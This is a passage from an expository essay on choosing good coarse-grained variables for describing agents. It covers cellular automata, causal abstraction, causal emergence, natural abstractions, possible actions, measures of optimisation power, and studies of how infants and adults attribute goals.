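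Their method applies the closure condition directly. They divide the row into blocks of *N* cells, choose a mapping that turns each block into a single coarse cell, and run the original rule for *N* steps. They then compare pairs of three-block neighbourhoods that differ only in details the mapping drops. If the middle blocks in every pair still map to the same coarse cell after the *N* steps, the mapping gives a new, coarser automaton. If any pair fails, they try another mapping or block size. The condition must hold exactly for every possible starting row.

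Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right, black and white, or both swapped. They suspect that they lacked the computing power to find mappings for these, although they can't exclude a deeper reason.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted the cars in each pair of cells and obtained an automaton with three colours, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The coarse automaton predicts how the jams will develop without recording which of the two cells a lone car is in.

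Rule 146 is more surprising because its patterns look random. If a coarse cell is black only when all three cells in its block are black, the coarse automaton follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. Changing a few cells in the starting row of rule 146 can alter the later fine-grained pattern over an ever-growing area. But if the change leaves the starting coarse row the same, it doesn't affect any later coarse row either.

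However, nobody had proved that rule 146 lacks a shortcut. Among the elementary rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof only for rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. One of their coarse-grainings of rule 110 merges only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, which barely simplifies the description. Another, which they call trivial, marks blocks with the pattern 01010. The rule never produces this pattern, so the coarse row goes blank after one step and stays blank.

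Israeli and Goldenfeld did somewhat better with a 14-colour automaton that is also capable of any computation, and whose designers, Albert and Culik, had left part of the rule table open. They filled the gaps by having cells keep their present colour, and could then track three kinds of persistent structure with a coarse automaton in which nothing ever changes. Their shorter paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, also describes an artificial case in which rules 110 and 128 run side by side without affecting each other. There is no shortcut for predicting the combined system, but one can still predict the rule 128 half by ignoring the other.

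These examples show that a system without a shortcut at the fine-grained level can still have a predictable coarse description. They are weaker evidence that the coarse questions we care about usually have easy answers, since the total of 240 includes coarse-grainings that discard very little or predict only a blank row. Still, with blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a valid mapping onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that coarse-graining works so often because the large-scale behaviour of a simple local rule is highly structured.

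### Refining variables until the past stops helping

Israeli and Goldenfeld could test thousands of mappings because they knew the fine-grained rule exactly. Most people start with a few observable quantities that interest them, and these often are not closed. Shalizi and Moore describe how to repair them in *What Is a Macrostate?*.

Suppose a ball moves at constant velocity and we record its position once a second. We can't predict its next position from its current one alone, because it might be moving left or right, but we can from its last two positions, because they give its velocity. We can therefore either keep a record of past positions or add velocity to our variables and discard the earlier positions.

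The general procedure groups all past records that give the same probabilities for the future, and each group is called a *causal state*. The causal states predict the observations as well as the full record does, and they are the coarsest states that do so. They also form a Markov chain, so they predict their own future. Shalizi and Moore propose that good macrostates are the states this procedure produces. In the café, the length of the woman's current run of tea mornings partly makes up for the missing distinction between A1 and A2. If the friend discovered that A1 was a settled taste and A2 a passing craving, he could record which one she had instead of the length of the run.

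The procedure can also show that a description is too detailed. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common axis, but the two ends of each rod are interchangeable. Recording which way the rods point along that axis would never improve a prediction, so a physicist could drop that information.

Good macro-variables can also be more efficient predictors than the fine-grained state. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, Shalizi and Moore calculate that about 87% of the information in its current internal energy is relevant to its future over millisecond steps. For the exact state of the atoms, the figure is 50%, even over nanosecond steps.

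*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) builds on the same theory and distinguishes three forms of closure. *Informational closure* means that the fine-grained past adds nothing to what the coarse past reveals about the coarse future. *Causal closure* means that every fine-grained distinction that affects the coarse future is visible at the coarse level. The paper proves that these two are equivalent. A simple example is a gas of *n* molecules in two connected chambers, where at each step a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability 0.75*q*, regardless of which 30 they are.

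*Computational closure* is defined using the simplest machine that could generate each process, a diagram of the process's causal states and the transitions between them. A coarse process is computationally closed if merging states in the fine-grained process's machine yields the coarse process's machine. Similarly, when a computer program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the electrons in the transistors. For macro-variables that depend only on the present fine-grained state, informational closure implies computational closure. The converse fails because a computationally closed process may still leave out fine-grained details that would improve predictions of its future.

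The case closest to a mental state is the Hopfield network, a standard model of memory in which many simple neurons switch on and off. Rosas and colleagues show that the similarities between the network's present activity and its stored patterns are closed. Individual neurons affect the future only through these similarities, so one can describe the network by which memory it is recalling. This works because the modeller calculates the connection strengths from the patterns. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a desire in a real brain, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are hard to apply to data from large systems.

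Closure is also too easy to satisfy. The outcome of a fair coin tossed every second is informationally closed, because nothing at any level predicts it. So is a quantity that always has the same value, wherever the system starts. Rosas and colleagues treat both as trivial, because the corresponding machine has only one state. They don't treat a constant quantity as trivial if its value depends on the starting state. For example, in an automaton that follows rule 150, with the ends of the row joined, the number of black cells stays odd or stays even forever, depending on the starting row. Whether the number is odd now therefore predicts whether it will be odd later. A useful set of macro-variables has to be closed, and its present state has to help predict its future.

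### Agreement under intervention

Variables that are closed when nobody interferes can still give wrong predictions when someone does. Suppose that A1 and A2 are equally common on the woman's tea mornings and stay that way, so the coarse probability of 0.20 is right on average. The friend then persuades her to prefer tea by praising a new blend, which always puts her in A2. Her chance of going back to coffee the next night is now 0.25. The coarse model was accurate only because the two tea states normally occur in fixed proportions, and the friend has changed those proportions.

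Theories of *causal abstraction* require the coarse and fine-grained descriptions to agree in such cases too. Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues gave an influential definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It uses a causal model at each level, a map τ from fine-grained states to coarse ones, and a map ω from permitted fine-grained interventions to coarse ones. For every permitted intervention *i*, carrying out *i* in the fine-grained model and then applying τ must give the same probabilities as carrying out ω(*i*) in the coarse model. This is the closure condition with interventions in place of the passage of time.

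Total cholesterol, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed in 2004, is a well-known example of a coarse variable that fails. It is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol, including LDL and HDL, which are associated with heart disease in different ways. The effect on the heart of raising total cholesterol by ten points therefore depends on which kind goes up. The total might still help a doctor predict which patients will fall ill.

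Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern objected in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) that Rubenstein's definition is too permissive, because it lets a modeller choose how interventions correspond separately from the map between states, and it can count two models as consistent because of a convenient choice of probabilities. In their stricter definitions, the map between states determines which interventions correspond, and the models must agree for any probabilities of the background conditions. The strictest definition also requires each coarse variable to depend on a separate group of fine-grained variables.

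Wants might not meet that last requirement. The same neurons may well contribute to the woman's desire for tea, her desire for company and her belief that the café is open, in which case no one could divide her neurons into separate groups for each. The friend could still influence her order by changing what she wants, but some ways of changing one want would also change others.

### Causal emergence and its critics

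The coarse variables discussed so far predict their own future no better than the fine-grained state does. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi claimed that a coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the fine-grained one, which they called causal emergence. Their measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits the present state provides about the next one when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often.

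Merging states can raise the measure. Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three with equal probability, and state 4 leads only to itself. Setting each state a quarter of the time gives 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or about 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 are merged, the system has two coarse states, each of which always leads to itself, and setting each half the time gives 1 bit.

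But the two calculations use different experiments. The experimenter chose state 4 a quarter of the time in the fine-grained one and half the time in the coarse one. If she chooses it equally often in both, the two figures match, at 0.81 bits for a quarter of the time and 1 bit for half. Coarse-graining can never increase this kind of information when the experiment stays the same.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a related criticism in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022). They traced the problem to averaging and to spreading interventions evenly regardless of the system under study. They also pointed out that the theory can merge states with different effects, which makes an intervention on the merged state ambiguous in the same way as an intervention on total cholesterol. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*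 (2026) still spreads interventions evenly, first across the coarse states and then across the fine-grained states inside each one.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of the even spread. He also acknowledges that the original theory picked out only one scale, when many systems seem to work at several. His new version starts from two properties that he finds in many existing measures of causation: how reliably a cause produces its effect, and how much the effect depends on that particular cause. He uses these to score each step on a path from the finest description to coarser ones, and credits each scale with whatever it adds. He also discards coarse-grainings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the fine-grained system, which removes many of the ambiguous ones.

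In the four-state example, one form of Hoel's new score rises from 0.41 to 1. He still sets every state at a given scale equally often, but here the increase doesn't depend entirely on that. The score works out to the number of bits divided by the most the states could carry. If the experimenter chooses state 4 a quarter of the time at both levels, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, which is 41% of the 2 bits that four states can carry and 81% of the 1 bit that two can. At least in this example, the coarse description is better because it carries the same information with fewer states. This is a form of compression, although Hoel regards his theory as showing that coarse descriptions add more than compression.

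An extreme preference for efficient coarse descriptions would also favor discarding most of what is interesting about a system. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later versions of the theory guard against this by requiring the coarse states to predict the fine-grained ones to a set accuracy. The friend's description doesn't have to meet this requirement, because he doesn't need to know about the woman's neurons. He also doesn't need her wants to have more causal power than her brain states, as long as changing her wants changes her orders.

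### Whether good coarse-grainings are found or chosen

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that entropy measures what an observer doesn't know about a system. One could extend this view to any macro-variable and say that coarse-graining reflects our limitations. If that is true of temperature, it is presumably also true of wants, which would make it more plausible that goals depend on an arbitrary reference point, as Abel and colleagues claim. Shalizi and Moore object that, on the purely subjective view, whether an ice cube melts would depend on how much somebody knows about it.

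The philosopher Katie Robertson defends coarse-graining in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2020). She argues that physicists choose a particular coarse-graining because the resulting variables obey a law of their own that doesn't include the discarded details, and not merely because instruments are imprecise. In later work she describes this autonomy as conditional irrelevance. The positions of the molecules affect what a gas will do, but given its temperature and volume, they make no further difference to its pressure, whether or not we choose to ignore them.

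John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out his *natural abstraction hypothesis* in forum posts including *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has two main parts. The first is that a system affects things far away from it only through a small summary of its details. For example, collisions in a gas soon scramble the information about where each molecule was but preserve the total energy. The second is that many kinds of minds, including AI systems, will learn to use these summaries as their concepts.

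Wentworth and David Lorell later gave precise conditions for such a summary, which they call a *natural latent*. Suppose we toss a bent coin a thousand times. Once we know the coin's bias, knowing the result of one toss doesn't help us predict another. We can also estimate the bias from any few hundred of the tosses. A natural latent likewise accounts for the connections between the parts of a system and can be recovered from different portions of it. Wentworth and Lorell prove results about when one observer's summary of this kind must be translatable into another's. The woman's taste for tea seems somewhat like the coin's bias. It shows up in her orders, her shopping and her kitchen cupboard, so people who each saw only one of these might form the same idea of what she likes.

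Their results assume that the observers make the same predictions about the same observations, which might not hold for beings that have different senses or are interested in different events. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner also argued in a 2023 review that the theorems then available fell well short of showing that minds converge on the same concepts, and that there was little experimental evidence of such convergence. The hypothesis is a reasonable conjecture about why people agree on so many coarse descriptions, but a defence of value-based descriptions shouldn't rest on it.

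Shalizi and Moore argue that we choose what to observe and predict, and the system's dynamics then determine which states predict it best. Israeli and Goldenfeld reach a similar conclusion from their automata, many of which have several valid coarse-grainings. The automaton's rule determines which coarse-grainings are valid, and the investigator picks one. A sleep researcher and a friend buying the drinks will describe the same woman with different variables, and neither is mistaken. But the friend's interest in her shoes wouldn't make their colour a good predictor of what she orders.

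This answers the objection that any coarse-graining is as good as any other. It doesn't answer the milder objection that we describe people by their values because we care about what they will order, buy and say. That is true, but a description is no less accurate when an observer has no interest in it, as with Dennett's Martians.

### Recognising a bad choice of variables

When a set of variables is bad, predicting from it often requires remembering the past. If the friend predicts better from his memory of last week than from his full description of today, the description is missing a variable that matters now. He may be able to find it, as physicists do with magnets. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before, but a physicist who measures its present magnetisation no longer needs that history.

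Another warning sign is that changes the description treats as the same have different results depending on how someone makes them. If the woman orders tea when being cold makes her "want tea", but not when an advertisement does so by making her curious, then "wanting tea" probably lumps together states that the friend should separate.

The time between predictions matters too. Shalizi and Moore point out that the pressure and energy of a litre of gas, at fixed temperature and with a fixed number of molecules, are useless for prediction if measured once a year, because the molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that the old readings are irrelevant. Pressure and energy are good variables over shorter periods. Similarly, a craving may predict a person's choices over the next hour, and a settled taste may predict them over the next year.

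Some bad variables never make a wrong prediction. The friend could define "wants tea" as "is in a microphysical state that will lead her to order tea". This variable would be right every time, but to find out its value he would have to run the complete simulation or wait for her to order. All the work would be in the mapping from the fine-grained state to the coarse one. Rosas and colleagues name the difficulty of computing that mapping as something that future work should take into account. People who attribute a desire only after seeing the action make the same mistake, and the cure is to require evidence of the desire that is available beforehand. (A different cost, the length of the description itself, matters when comparing it with a mechanical one.)

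Finally, the friend shouldn't expect the woman's wants alone to be enough to predict what she orders. If he records only that she prefers tea, she will seem to change her mind whenever the café runs out of it, and he will turn to last week's orders to explain why she ordered coffee today. To predict her order from the present alone, he also has to know what she believes is on the menu and what she can afford.

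## Defining a possible action and an optimising one

Suppose the friend has chosen his variables well and knows what the woman wants, what she believes is on the menu and what she can afford. He still needs a rule to predict her order. The usual rule, a naive form of the optimality assumption, is that the action she takes serves her values better than most of the actions she could have taken. He also needs some such rule to infer what she wants from what she orders.

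The assumption implies very little until someone specifies what she could have done. If the possible actions are to ask for tea, coffee or water, then ordering tea implies that she prefers it to the other two. If they include everything her muscles could do in the next ten seconds, nearly all of them are twitches, mumbles and falls. She would prefer ordering any drink to most of those, so the friend would learn that she wants a drink more than she wants to fall over, but not which drink she likes.

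### Alternatives for a deterministic agent

If the woman is a deterministic system, physics allows her only one order, so we have no alternatives to compare it with when we assume it is optimal. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, answers that she has alternatives at a coarser level of description. An action is *agentially* possible if it is consistent with the history of the agent and her surroundings, as described by a theory of human action, even if the full physical history rules it out.

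In List's model, a coarse-graining σ maps the physical state *h*(*t*) at time *t* to an agential state σ(*h*(*t*)). An action is agentially possible at *t* if it occurs in some physically possible history whose agential states match the actual ones up to *t*, even if its physical states differ.

For example, the woman could be in either of two physical states as she stands at the counter, thirsty, with five pounds and a clear view of the board. The states differ only in the timing of a few nerve impulses, but one leads her to order tea and the other coffee. Both correspond to the same agential state, which therefore has two possible futures even though each physical state has only one. Physics can thus be deterministic while the agent has more than one possible action.

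G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended an older proposal, that she could have ordered coffee if she would have succeeded had she tried. List rejects this because it would still count someone with an obsession as able to do otherwise, even if they were psychologically incapable of trying anything else. He also rejects an analysis in terms of general dispositions, using the case of a pianist who normally plays a sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. This case also matters for inferring values, because an observer who counted a flawless performance among the pianist's possible actions that day would have to conclude that she didn't much want to pass.

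What someone can do also depends on which facts we hold fixed. List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can in view of" something, even if the speaker doesn't say what. For example, a traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but she may be able to take only the bus in view of her budget.

This flexibility helps with a problem with using List's possibilities for the optimality assumption. Suppose that the agential state includes the woman's wants, and that psychology improves until wants and beliefs fully determine what people order. Each agential state then has only one possible future, and coffee is no longer possible for her. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would remove the ability to do otherwise, although he thinks we are unlikely to get one. But it would be strange if the friend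 lost his alternatives just as his theory became perfect. The friend can avoid this by holding fixed the menu, her money and her ability to speak, but not her wants. Coffee is then possible because someone in her position who wanted it could get it.

Decision theorists already identify an agent's options before ranking them by her preferences. List uses the same separation between options and preferences to answer the worry that an action with real alternatives would be a fluke. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other, recanting was possible for him, but he could not endorse it given his convictions.

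Some philosophers think List's reconciliation fails. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and concludes that physical determinism rules out alternatives at the agential level. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details bear on what an agent can do. These objections matter a great deal for free will but less for the friend, who needs a set of alternatives that yields good predictions. He can leave open whether the woman was free in the sense required for praise or blame.

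### Reasoning about an action that nobody takes

To say that tea served her better than coffee, we also need to know what would have happened if she had ordered coffee. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, explains why this is hard for an agent reasoning about itself. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. An agent in the real world is part of the world it reasons about, so its own choice is a fact about that world, and only one of its possible actions ever happens.

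The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. A common way to evaluate an action *a* is to average the payoffs *u* over the cases in which the agent takes it:

E[*U* | *a*] = Σ *u* · P(*u* and *a*) / P(*a*).

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $5, then P(*a*) is zero for taking the $10, and the formula divides by zero.

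An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong even without this certainty. Suppose it takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. If the statement had a proof, the agent would eventually find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true, because the agent would get $5.
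3. The second half would be true as well, because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can prove the statement itself.

So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

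Adding some uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent does many things badly, so it keeps turning left. An outside observer can make a similar mistake about the woman. Among the physical states in which she asks for water on a cold morning, those most like her actual state may be ones in which she feels ill. Water would then look like a bad choice because of the illness.

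The friend can mostly avoid these problems because he is not the one choosing. Like the person playing the video game, he can treat her order as an input to his model. He sets it to "coffee", leaves the weather, the menu and her wants as they were, and works out what follows. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it depends on a boundary between the woman and the café. The boundary is harder to draw if the environment contains accurate predictions of the agent. If the barista knows her well enough to start making tea before she speaks, then "she orders coffee, and everything before that stays the same" describes a situation that almost never occurs.

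### Exact and approximate maximisation

Once the friend has a set of possible actions, he can state the optimality assumption formally. Let *V*(*a*) be how well action *a*, including any later consequences, serves the woman's values.

In the strictest version, exact maximisation, she always takes an action with the highest *V*. If several actions tie, Orseau and colleagues have the agent choose among them at random. A single order of coffee on a cold morning would refute exact maximisation, unless the friend revised her values.

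The planner that errs with probability ε, known as *epsilon-greedy* choice, is more forgiving. If *n* of the *N* possible actions are best, then

P(*a*) = (1 − ε)/*n* if *a* is one of the best, and ε/(*N* − *n*) if it is not.

In a third version, *Boltzmann* choice, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions *b*. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches exact maximisation. For the three drinks on a cold morning, the probabilities are as follows.

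| Drink | Value | Exact maximisation | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Coffee | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The epsilon-greedy woman is as likely to order water by mistake as coffee, although she would mind the water much more. Under Boltzmann choice, bad mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which seems closer to how people behave. But to use the Boltzmann formula, we need to know how much better one drink is than another, while for the other two we only need to know which is best.

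The friend usually doesn't know ε. Orseau and colleagues handle this by averaging over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. This works in their setting but gives an odd result when there are only two possible actions. Suppose the café sells only tea and coffee, and she orders tea on nine mornings out of ten. She might want tea and make a mistake one time in ten, or she might want coffee and make a mistake nine times in ten. Averaging over ε makes her record equally probable either way, so the record is no evidence about which she wants.

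If the friend restricts ε to values below one half, so that she gets what she wants more often than not, the same ten orders are about 170 times more probable if she wants tea. Nothing in her behaviour supplied that restriction. It is the optimality assumption, and it also excludes degenerate decompositions in which an agent reliably does the opposite of what it wants. (With water on the menu too, averaging over all values of ε does favour tea, by a factor of 256. But this is only because the formula expects mistakes to be spread evenly, and a coffee lover's nine mistakes would all have been tea.)

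### Margins and ranks

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used a different criterion in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), an early paper on recovering a reward function from a policy. From the many reward functions that make a given policy optimal, including the zero function, Ng and Russell choose one under which the observed policy wins by a large margin. They maximise the sum over all states *s* of

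*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − max *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where π(*s*) is the action the policy takes, the maximum runs over the other actions, and *Q* is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the policy. When they have only recordings of behaviour, they maximise the policy's lead over a growing collection of other policies instead.

Doubling every reward would double the margin, so the method caps the size of the rewards and adds a penalty that favours small and simple ones. The margin criterion excludes the zero function, but it can also exaggerate the strength of a preference. A woman who only slightly prefers tea and never makes mistakes orders it every time, and the criterion would tend to represent her preference as being as strong as the cap and the penalty allow.

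One can avoid the sizes of rewards altogether by counting how many alternatives would have been at least as good. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes this for outcomes and extends it to plans. If *k* of *N* possibilities are at least as good as the actual one, counting that one itself, the *optimisation power* in bits is

log₂(*N*/*k*).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes, which scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. A result that only one possibility in a million would match scores about 20 bits. The naive assumption that her action is better than most possible actions means only that it scores more than 1 bit, which is a very weak requirement.

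A high score is not always evidence of an agent. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that none is present, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The friend needs to know how probable the result is if she was pursuing the goal and how probable it is if she wasn't. Unlike a rank, the epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann formulas give the first probability.

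Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, apply a similar idea to whole policies. Leaving out the parts of their definition that deal with agents as programs within a physical world, an agent with policy π* scores

*g* = −log P(*L*(π) ≤ *L*(π*)),

where *L* is the expected loss (lower is better) and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. Suppose the woman faces three situations, a cold morning, a hot morning and a cold morning with no tea left, and can ask for any of three drinks in each. There are 27 policies. If only hers gets the best available drink every time, and the baseline treats all 27 equally, she scores log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. She gets credit for adapting to her situation, which a single order could not reveal.

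Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simpler policies. If the three policies of always asking for the same drink share half the probability, and the other 24 share the rest equally, her score rises to log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits.

### How the answer depends on the alternatives counted

Suppose the café sells 100 items and tea is the one she likes best. Her order is the best of 100 possible actions, which gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Another observer divides what she could do at the counter into 10,000 sequences of movements. Ten of these get her tea, because she could ask loudly, ask quietly or point, and none of the others gets her anything she likes as much. The same order now gives log₂(10,000/10), or about 10 bits.

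The score rose because most of the extra movements don't get her anything. If the finer division had instead split each of the 100 orders into 100 movements, 100 of the 10,000 would have been as good, and the score would still be 6.6. The underlying difficulty is that trying at random requires a probability for each alternative, and a list of alternatives doesn't supply those probabilities. The post *How to measure optimisation power* raises this difficulty when it questions what "a million random tries" is supposed to mean.

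*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which is what an observer expects to happen if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If the barista starts a pot of tea for her unprompted on nine mornings out of ten, an outcome this good had a probability of 0.9 anyway, so getting it scores only about 0.15 bits. This is a sensible way to measure how much difference she made, but it doesn't measure how much she likes tea.

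The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, measure how efficiently organisms search for solutions by comparing the resources they use with those a random walk would need. They report that amoebas following a chemical signal, and flatworms regrowing their heads in a barium solution, are between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficient than a random walk, even on conservative assumptions. But a random walk does worse in a larger space, so such figures depend partly on the space the investigator chooses.

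Boltzmann choice has a similar weakness. If the café replaces its one coffee with ten varieties, each worth 0.6 to the woman, the probability that she orders tea falls from 0.87 to 0.42, although she likes tea as much as before. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu raised an objection of this kind to a closely related theory of choice. Exact maximisation and epsilon-greedy choice give tea the same probability as before, because it is still the best option.

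An observer can also get a high score by choosing the values after seeing what the system did. *Draft introduction to optimization* acknowledges that anyone can declare the path a system followed to be its goal and call the system a strong optimiser. Yudkowsky considers 30 coin tosses that give a random-looking string. A mind that wanted exactly that string would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation, but stating the goal would take about as long as listing the tosses. This is why the length of a goal-based description matters when comparing it with a mechanical one.

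The most serious errors come from options that the agent didn't know about. Suppose the café also sells hot chocolate, and the friend thinks it equally likely that the woman's favourite is chocolate or tea, with the other in second place. She orders tea. If all four drinks were possible actions and ε is 0.1, she would order tea with probability 0.9 if it is her favourite and 0.033 if chocolate is. Her order therefore raises the friend's confidence that she prefers tea from 50% to 96%. But suppose the chocolate was listed on a second board behind a pillar and she never saw it. She would then have ordered tea with probability 0.9 either way, and his confidence should still be 50%. Because he wrongly assumed that she knew about the chocolate, he has become too confident that she prefers tea, and more mornings like this would make him surer of it.

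He could correct this by removing the chocolate from her possible actions, or by leaving it in and representing her beliefs separately. The second is better if he wants to predict what she'll do when someone moves the pillar.

Choosing possible actions is therefore another case of coarse-graining, and a similar test applies. A good grouping puts two movements together if the difference between them doesn't matter under the values in question. The ten ways of getting tea then count as one action, and all the movements that get her nothing count as another. This leaves the second observer with 101 actions instead of 10,000 and a score of about 6.7 bits, nearly the same as the first observer's 6.6. The friend still has some choices to make, because he needs some idea of what she might care about before he can group anything. If she were an actor practising accents, the ten ways of asking for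 tea might not be equivalent to her.

### Optimisation without actions

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* without mentioning actions. It is a system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. A house with a working thermostat and heater is an example, because it approaches the set temperature from a wide range of starting temperatures and returns to it after someone opens a window for a minute.

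Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require separating the agent from its environment or working out what the agent could have done instead. One can check whether a system meets the definition by physically disturbing the system and seeing whether it recovers. For example, the friend can test whether the woman and the café form a system that tends towards her having tea by hiding the teapot, handing her the wrong cup or sending her to the wrong counter.

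Two years earlier, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan had objected to definitions that rely only on a system's effects. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and most other ways of arranging the same plastic would let the water out. If we count those arrangements as the alternatives, the cap achieves a rare and specific outcome, but it would be absurd to say it is optimising for anything. Filan's other example was his liver. It is good for his bank balance, since he would earn less without it, but it isn't optimising for money. He concluded that whether something is an optimiser depends on how it works inside as well as on its effects.

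Flint's definition excludes both examples. If someone takes the cap off and tips the bottle, nothing puts the water back, so the capped bottle isn't robust to that disturbance. The liver is part of a larger optimising system, the person, and the definition doesn't apply to parts on their own.

However, the marble in the mixing bowl qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl and does so again if someone nudges it. Flint accepts such cases as simple optimising systems, which is reasonable if the aim is to define optimisation. But this means that being an optimising system is not enough to justify describing something by its values. The marble recovers from a push but, unlike Mr. Gardner on his drive home, it has no other route to try if something blocks its way. An observer who wants to say how robust a system is also has to decide which disturbances to count and how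 to compare them, much as he had to decide which alternatives to count when measuring optimisation power.

### How people attribute goals

People seem to make something like the naive assumption from an early age. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle reached a larger one by jumping over a block between them. When the infants lost interest, the experimenters took away the block and showed two new animations. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. Another group, which had first seen the circle jump when the block was not in its way, showed no such difference.

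The infants apparently expected the circle to take the most efficient route open to it, and the block determined which routes were open. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) found the same pattern in nine-month-olds but not in six-month-olds. Gergely and Csibra argue that infants use a principle of efficiency to relate an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, and can work out any one of the three from the other two.

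Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When her hands were busy holding a blanket around her, only 21% did. Gergely and colleagues suggested that infants thought the adult must have had a reason to use her head when she could have used her hands, but saw no such reason when her hands were occupied. If that is right, the infants' interpretation depended on an action that the adult didn't take. But Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) offered a simpler explanation. Infants have to lean on their hands to lower their heads, so it may have been easier for them to copy an adult whose hands were resting on the table.

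Studies of adults have tested the assumption more quantitatively. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a figure moving through a small maze with three possible goals, stopped it partway, and asked how likely each goal was. They compared the answers with a model that applies Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

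and uses Boltzmann choice for the probability of the actions. A version in which the figure could change its goal along the way matched people's average ratings with a correlation of about 0.97, compared with about 0.82 for one in which the goal stayed fixed.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) later tested a situation much like the hot chocolate behind the pillar. A hungry student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he was hoping for a third truck, the Mexican one, which wasn't there that day. They can do this only by considering what he believed might be possible. The inferences of a model that inferred beliefs and desires together had a correlation of about 0.90 with people's ratings of his desires and about 0.76 with their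 ratings of his beliefs.

Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Tenenbaum (2016) call the general theory the *naive utility calculus*. In this theory, people expect one another to maximise utility, which is the reward of an outcome minus the cost of getting it. If the woman walks ten minutes in the rain for tea when there is coffee next door, we conclude that she wants the tea quite a lot. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) found signs of this reasoning in a study of 80 ten-month-olds. The infants watched a character reach two targets equally often but go to more trouble for one, for instance by jumping a higher wall. When both targets were then easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character chose the one it had worked less hard for.

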